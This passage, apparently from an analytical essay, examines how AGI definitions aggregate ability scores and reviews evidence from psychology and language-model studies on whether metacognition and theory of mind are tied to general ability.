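| Reading and writing | 100% |
| Mathematics | 100% |
| General knowledge | 90% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 70% |
| Hearing | 60% |
| Working memory | 40% |
| Recall from long-term memory | 40% |
| Vision | 40% |
| Speed | 30% |
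| Storing new long-term memories | 0% |

The arithmetic mean is 57%. The geometric mean is 0% because it multiplies the scores together and one of them is zero. The harmonic mean also falls to 0% as any score approaches zero. Fourati considers raising the score for storing memories to 30% and leaving the rest unchanged. The arithmetic mean would rise only to 60%, but the geometric mean would rise to 54% and the harmonic mean to 49%.

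To avoid relying on one value of p, Fourati averages the results over all values from −1 to 1. GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%, based on slightly earlier scores that gave GPT-5 an arithmetic mean of 58%. Fourati's geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16% instead of 0% because the calculation replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The result depends heavily on that number. With the scores in the table, using 0.0001% gives a geometric mean of 15%, while using 1% gives 39%. Fourati suggests that the number could represent the smallest ability a test can detect, but does not measure what that is.

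Even the strict means do not make theory of mind necessary unless the pass mark is very high. These are the scores of systems that are perfect except for one missing ability:

| Missing ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 98% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| Avoiding false recall | 96% | 95.0% | 93.8% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 90% | 0% | 0% |

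Theory of mind makes so little difference because testers first add its score to those of four other abilities in the same domain, so a system without it can still score 80% there. If theory of mind were a separate domain, that system's geometric mean would be 0%. The same would happen if testers used the geometric mean within each domain too. When Fourati tried this, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning fell from 70% to 19%, because the model had scored zero at working out an unstated rule from feedback. Researchers can therefore make an ability necessary or unnecessary by moving it to another part of the list.

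DeepMind's framework avoids averaging across faculties, but testers must still combine the results within each one. A system without theory of mind might read social cues and negotiate well enough to get a respectable score for social cognition. A lack of metacognition would be easier to detect because metacognition has its own score.

### Should strengths make up for weaknesses?

Hendrycks and his co-authors share some of Fourati's concern. They warn that a system could score 90% while being unable to store any new long-term memories, and they recommend publishing the whole profile, not just the total. Fourati also points out that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model, are closer to its 24% than to its arithmetic mean. This is weak support because the tests use different scales.

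Using a strict mean also assumes that every ability is necessary, which is the claim that needs proof. A system without long-term memory scores zero because the designer of the score decided that memory is indispensable, not because anyone observed that such systems fail at a wide range of tasks. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to see whether other abilities can make up for the missing one.

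Suppose an assistant cannot store new memories but writes everything important in a notebook and rereads it each morning. *A Definition of AGI* calls workarounds like this "capability contortions" that hide a weakness. It argues that relying on a long text held in working memory takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. The DeepMind researchers would instead test the whole system, including any built-in tools, although they accept that tools can make it harder to tell what a test is measuring. For AGI in the breadth sense, relying on the notebook is a problem only if it stops the assistant from doing some of its tasks.

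### Generality or likeness to people?

Both tests compare machines with people, so critics can object that they measure likeness to people instead of general intelligence. A machine that can do almost any job might still score low if it works in unfamiliar ways. Aguilera Briones also questions whether a test designed for people measures the same thing in a machine. For example, repeating a long list of numbers tests a person's memory, but a program can do it by copying its input.

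*A Definition of AGI* responds to the first objection by noting that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. This is a good reason to think a system that matched people in every ability would be general. But we cannot tell from a single example which of its features are essential, so the reply does not establish that an AGI needs every ability on the list.

The forum post *a bad definition of agi* criticises the test from the opposite direction, arguing that language models lack something that most people have but nobody has yet defined precisely. The blogger asked a model to make a change and then asked whether the change had been a good idea, and the model essentially answered "absolutely not". The post compares this to a hairdresser who gives customers exactly the haircut they ask for and then tells them it looks awful. A person with good metacognition and theory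 of mind would probably have raised the problem before making the change, but a system might do well on separate tests of these abilities and still fail to use them without being asked.

Arguments about whether AGI has arrived often depend on which standard people use. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. In Information Age's *openai says the agi era is here experts disagree*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh doubted that Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and expected it to fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Walsh was using the human-profile sense of AGI, so even if he was right, Astra could still be an AGI in the breadth sense.

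Aguilera Briones proposes judging definitions of AGI before judging machines. The method rates each definition on whether it is testable, requires breadth, says how autonomous a system must be, sets a clear standard of comparison, and keeps its rules stable over time. It also records who wrote the definition, who benefits from it and who decides that a system has met it. *A Definition of AGI* gets the highest rating for testability, breadth and its standard of comparison, and a middle rating for autonomy and stability. Aguilera Briones does not combine the ratings into one score, because that would hide the disagreements the method is meant to reveal.

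Aguilera Briones accepts the objection that a system that already does most of an educated adult's paid work should not also need a human-like memory to count as an AGI as a legitimate argument for choosing a different definition, but not as evidence that the system meets this one. Similarly, removing metacognition and theory of mind from a list of requirements does not show that a machine can do an adult's work without them. Testing that would require comparing how well machines that differ in these abilities do the work.

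## Whether these abilities rise and fall with general ability

Researchers can look for a link between an ability and generality by giving many people or machines a range of tests and checking whether those who are good at the ability also tend to score well on the other tests. Psychologists have compared people this way for more than a century, and researchers now do the same with language models.

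### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they lie on a perfect upward line and 0 if neither helps to predict the other in this way. As Ilić and Gignac (2023) report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, the average correlation between different mental tests in people is about 0.45 to 0.50. They found stronger correlations among 591 language models, for example on these four tests:

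| | Word problems | Algebra and statistics | US history | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Algebra and statistics | 0.80 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| US history | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Health | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1 |

Since all the correlations are positive, one number can summarise the four scores fairly well. Principal component analysis finds the weighted total that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. Here that total accounts for about 85%, whereas for four uncorrelated tests it would account for 25%. Factor analysis is similar but separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each one. If a single dimension accounts for much of the shared variation, psychologists call it a general factor. In people, it typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation.

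These percentages also depend on the number of tests. If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the best weighted total accounts for (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k of the variation. When r is 0.5, the total accounts for 62.5% with four tests and 54% with 12. Percentages from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

A general factor need not come from a general ability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, describes several other explanations for it. One, from the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, is that each test draws on many small skills, some of which other tests also use. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills and each test uses 50 of them at random. Two tests will then share 25 skills on average, which gives a correlation of 0.5, about what psychologists find in people. Another explanation is that improving one skill helps improve others, as when a child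 who reads well learns more mathematics from books. So the general factor alone does not support the argument that a single capacity produces people's distinctive abilities.

### Why a correlation shows neither necessity nor sufficiency

If metacognition and general ability have a correlation of 0.5 and both are normally distributed, a third of people will be in the top half for one and the bottom half for the other. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the share is still about one in seven.

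Even a perfect correlation would not settle whether AGI requires these abilities. It would compare people with more of an ability to people with less, and might not apply to someone with none. It would also describe only the people or machines in the sample, while a claim of necessity covers every possible AGI.

Something can be necessary for intelligence without correlating with test scores. Nobody can take an intelligence test without a working heart, but having one does not correlate with the results, because everyone who takes the test has one. Similarly, if all people have enough metacognition for general intelligence, having more might not affect their scores.

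### Intelligence scores in people

Analogy has the closest connection with intelligence scores, partly because psychologists use analogies to measure intelligence. Ilić and Gignac list analogical reasoning among the methods that make up fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard test of fluid reasoning, people see a grid of patterns with one missing and choose the pattern that completes the relations between the others.

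Theory of mind is more weakly correlated with intelligence, at least on one popular test. In Reading the Mind in the Eyes, people look at photographs of eyes and choose which of four words best describes what each person is thinking or feeling. A 2014 meta-analysis by Baker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between scores on this test and intelligence scores, so differences in intelligence account for about 6% of the variation in scores on the test.

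Metacognition also correlates only weakly with intelligence across many pooled studies, and the strength of the correlation depends on how researchers measure metacognition. But metacognition helps predict school results even after researchers control for intelligence.

Metacognition may not be a single ability. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, gave 181 young adults four tasks in which they remembered pairs of words, answered general-knowledge questions, judged which circle had more dots, and added up the numbers in a string such as 7A5N2 while remembering the letters. After each answer, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. The researchers calculated how informative each person's confidence was, given their skill at the task. This measure was significantly correlated in five of the six pairs of tasks, including some pairs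 on which people's accuracy was unrelated. This suggests that metacognitive sensitivity carries over to some extent from one task to another.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Each task had only 40 questions, so the estimate for any one person is noisy. The researchers also replaced the measure they had planned to use, the area under the type-2 ROC curve. Their reason was sound, since that measure depends partly on skill at the task.

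Other studies disagree about how much carries over. *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* compared two tasks in about 470 people and found a correlation of only 0.09 on the same kind of measure. People's general level of confidence, whether or not they were right, was much more consistent, with a correlation of 0.52. Noise may explain part of the difference. If only 30% of the variation in each score were real, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.09.

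*Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* reports a correlation of 0.37 between people's metacognitive ability on a memory task and on a task in which the right choice occasionally changes. Within each task, metacognitive ability was almost unrelated to accuracy, with correlations of −0.03 and 0.06. Someone can therefore be good at a task and poor at judging their own answers to it. But accuracy on one task is not general intelligence, and any measure that corrects for skill will remove some of the connection between skill and metacognition.

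### Cases where the abilities come apart

Some autistic people score high on intelligence tests but poorly on tests of theory of mind. In a 2001 study by Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues, 15 autistic adults with an average IQ of 115 scored about 22 out of 36 on the Eyes test, while 14 other adults of similar IQ scored about 31. Such people are generally intelligent by any ordinary standard, so general intelligence does not require a typical level of skill on this test. However, the autistic adults scored well above the 9 expected from guessing, so they had the ability to some degree.

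Critics doubt that the tests measure theory of mind. The Eyes test may depend more on recognising and naming emotions than on reasoning about beliefs. Autistic adults with high intelligence usually pass simple false-belief tests. In 2019 Gernsbacher and Yergeau argued that several classic findings had failed to replicate and that different tests of theory of mind often give inconsistent results. If they are right, neither the autistic adults' scores nor the correlation of 0.24 shows whether theory of mind rises and falls with intelligence.

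Metacognition can also differ between groups of similar intelligence, as Nicholson and colleagues found when they compared autistic children with others.

Brain injuries provide more direct evidence, because they can change one ability in a person who already had the others. Mazancieux and colleagues cite a study in which damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, made patients worse at judging their own perceptual decisions but not their own memories. In 1989 Janowsky and colleagues reported that patients with frontal-lobe damage remembered sentences about as well as healthy people, but were worse at predicting which forgotten words they would recognise. Brain damage can therefore impair self-monitoring without impairing the task being monitored. But these patients had lost only part of their metacognition, and had learned to read, speak and reason before their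 injuries, so their cases do not show that someone could acquire those abilities without any metacognition.

### General factors in language models

Ilić and Gignac took scores for 3,862 models from a public website in March 2024 and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The average correlation among all 12 tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor (a correlation of 0.54), though the gains were largest up to about 10 billion parameters.

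The general factor was stronger in the models than in people, but the models' tests made this result more likely. They often had hundreds of questions, which reduces noise, and none measured spatial ability. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was lower, at 0.63. Ilić and Gignac expected the tests to form four groups, including reasoning and mathematics. Besides the general factor, they found only one group, which combined reading with specialised knowledge. They leave open whether the models' scores reflect intelligence or only what the models have learned.

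Two studies from 2026 found general factors in newer models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed results for many models from Artificial Analysis, while Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 of those had scores on all five of Krakauer's main tests:

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation on one dimension |
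|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Part of the 90% comes from progress over time. Newer models do better than older ones on everything, which makes any two tests correlate even if they measure unrelated skills. Krakauer therefore calculated how far each model scored above or below what was expected for its release date. One dimension still accounted for 77% of these differences.

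Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have specialised. It accounted for 92% of the variation on the five tests among models from 2023 and early 2024, and 77% among those from April to September 2024. But each group contained only seven models, and Krakauer warns that the small samples make most of the conclusions provisional. In every group large enough to test, a statistical check supported one general dimension but not a second.

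Krakauer argues that the general factor also hides trade-offs, such as one between knowledge and coding. After removing that factor from the scores, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between tests were negative, with an average of −0.24. This is much weaker evidence of trade-offs than it looks. When five tests contribute about equally to the general score, removing it leaves only how far each result is above or below a model's own average. These differences must add up to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation to be about −0.25 whether or not there are trade-offs. The individual correlations are more informative. For example, difficult mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated (0.59), as were simple arithmetic and coding (0.53).

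None of these factor analyses included a separate test of metacognition or theory of mind, so they cannot show whether either rises with general ability. Haznitrama and colleagues did test ten models on Raven's matrices, spatial updating and adapting to changed rules. The models' average scores on these three kinds of test correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. But scores on the picture version of the matrices were almost unrelated to the benchmark average (0.09). They correlated strongly with scores on ARC-AGI-2 in the six models with results for both (0.87). Solving visual analogies may therefore be a fairly separate skill in these models. With so few models, one unusual score could change any of these figures considerably.

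### CogBattery

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, included both metacognition and theory of mind in a larger comparison. They adapted 13 tasks from experiments on people and gave them to 54 models that anyone can download. The models came from 23 families, such as Llama and Qwen, and had between 0.36 billion and 141 billion parameters. The researchers sorted the tasks into five groups according to the abilities that psychologists use them to study:

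| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Working memory | Repeating digits; spotting a letter that appeared two or three steps earlier; recalling letters while checking sums |
| Cognitive control | Naming a colour label while ignoring a conflicting word; reporting the middle arrow in a row; responding to only one of two colours |
| Episodic memory | Recalling a word list; telling studied words from similar ones; remembering who provided information |
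| Social reasoning | Answering false-belief questions; following beliefs about other people's beliefs |
| Metacognition | Rating confidence in answers; betting on answers |

One broad dimension accounted for 39% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with about 8% if the 13 tasks had been uncorrelated. A model's score on this dimension correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of its parameter count. When Hou and colleagues removed the effect of size from every task, the leading dimension accounted for 27%. So larger models tended to do better across the tasks, but size did not explain everything the tasks had in common.

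The confidence task followed this trend. Among the models in this study, the area under the type-2 ROC curve, a measure of metacognitive sensitivity, tended to rise by about 0.12 for each tenfold increase in parameters.

#### Did the groups matter?

If metacognition is a distinct ability in these models, how well a model bets on its answers should help predict how informative its confidence ratings are, beyond what its general score predicts. Hou and colleagues tested this for all five groups of tasks. They left out one family of models at a time and used the other families to work out how to predict the score on each task from a general score on the remaining 12 tasks. They then added the average score on the other tasks in the same group and checked whether the predictions for the left-out family improved.

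The average error fell by 3%, but the 95% interval ran from a 6% increase to a 6% reduction. The researchers also tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes, and about 15% did at least as well as the psychologists' categories. Tasks in the same group also correlated no more strongly than tasks from different groups.

The test can usually detect real groups that are about as distinct as those in a sample of people. The researchers simulated 100 sets of scores with groups this distinct, and in 97 of them, no more than 5% of arbitrary divisions matched the true one. However, the estimated improvement in prediction was clearly above zero in only 26 of the sets.

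For metacognition, the problem may lie in the tasks. On the betting task, 37 of the 54 models always made the same bet. Gemma 3 27B classified 87% of the items correctly but bet low every time. When the researchers relabelled the bets as A and B and swapped the labels, 30 of the 51 models they retested chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whatever it stood for. Their bets mostly reflected a preference for a label, which would explain why they did not predict much about confidence.

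The confidence ratings also left out some of the information in the models. Their average area under the curve was 0.57, compared with 0.71 for people. For 41 models, Hou and colleagues could also calculate confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to the two possible answers, and that measure averaged 0.76. Tests of stated confidence and internal probabilities can therefore rank the same models differently, and a study that uses only one may misjudge how metacognition relates to general ability.

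#### How far the results reach

Hou and colleagues tested 54 models but no closed ones, which include the most capable. Only three of the 54 wrote out a chain of thought before answering, and only nine of the others had 27 billion parameters or more. The results therefore mostly describe small models without extended reasoning, and today's leading systems might show a different pattern. The battery also has no separate test of analogy or metaphor.

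Converting the tasks to text also changed what some of them measure. In the word-list task, the list remains available to the model, which can do well by rereading it. Nobody gave people the text versions, so it is hard to separate the effect of the format from a real difference between people and models. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot show that the models lack abilities such as metacognition.

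Larger models were not consistently closer to people either. On seven of the 13 tasks, more than 70% of models differed from the human average by more than the typical spread among people. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes human-level performance, which matches how well people do, from human-like performance, which also matches their errors and uncertainty. AGI in the breadth sense requires only human-level performance.

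### What would be stronger evidence

A correlation between an ability and general performance would be more convincing if it survived control for size, training data and release date. Suppose theory of mind and breadth have a correlation of r with each other, and correlations of a and b with size. Their correlation among models of the same size is then approximately:

(r − a × b) ÷ √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

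If a and b are both 0.8 and r is 0.64, the result is 0, so size explains the whole connection. If r is 0.8, the result is 0.44, so size explains only part of it. Hou and colleagues adjusted for size in a similar way across their tasks, but differences in training could still explain the remaining connections.

The tests must also measure the abilities they are meant to measure. Ying and colleagues asked 117 people to answer questions from nine AI benchmarks, including two on theory of mind. On average, participants' answers agreed with the official ones only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, agreement was 45%, slightly worse than guessing. If models lose marks for giving the answer most people would give, a correlation between such scores and breadth may be weak evidence about the ability being tested.

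#### Damaging one ability

Unlike correlations, experiments that change an ability can show cause and effect. If damaging only a model's theory of mind made the model worse at planning, teaching and other tasks, then it needed theory of mind, or something closely tied to it, for those tasks.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, tried something close to this. They estimated which parameters most affected a model's answers to theory-of-mind stories and excluded those that most affected its predictions of ordinary text. They then overwrote the chosen parameters, typically a few in every 100,000, with an average value. Overwriting the same number at random had almost no effect. The targeted damage lowered scores in most of the models, though not in all of them:

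| Model | Theory-of-mind score before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.7% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.9% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 38.3% | 38.1% |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 61.8% | 63.4% |

Most of the damaged models also did worse on a test of knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects, and many became worse at simply repeating a text. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to the way most of these models keep track of the positions of words. Jamba, which handles word positions differently, was unharmed. A model that tracks word positions poorly will do worse on stories about beliefs and on much else, so the shared decline does not show that general performance depends on theory of mind.

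The size of the losses is also uncertain, because the researchers tried many amounts of damage and reported the one that lowered each model's theory-of-mind score most. The damage did not always lower scores on false-belief stories. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct improved from 18.5% to 54.5% on one kind of false-belief story, but fell from 77% to 40% on a version in which the character learns the truth. Its average score hardly changed, which hid both effects.

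In a better experiment, researchers would first check that the damaged model could still read, copy and remember ordinary text. They would then compare the results with those of equally severe damage to another ability. It may be hard to damage only theory of mind, because Sahin and colleagues found that a language model used mostly the same parts to handle outdated beliefs and outdated photographs. The researchers would also retrain the damaged model without restoring the missing ability. If the model still regained its breadth, the ability was useful to the original model but not necessary for breadth.

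#### Training one ability

The opposite experiment would be to teach a model one ability and check whether it improves at unrelated tasks. Saxena and colleagues briefly trained Llama-3.1-8B on one question about mental states, and its answers to another such question improved. But both questions concerned theory of mind, so the result does not show that the model became more general.

To test whether better metacognition broadens a model's abilities, researchers could train one copy of the model to judge when its answers are wrong and give a second copy an equal amount of training on something else, such as geography facts. They would need the second copy because almost any training might help a little. They would then test both on mathematics, negotiation, planning and other tasks that neither had practised. If the first copy improved more on most of these tasks, better metacognition would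 have broadened its abilities. But if a third copy reached the same breadth through different training, with no gain in metacognition, that gain would not have been necessary.
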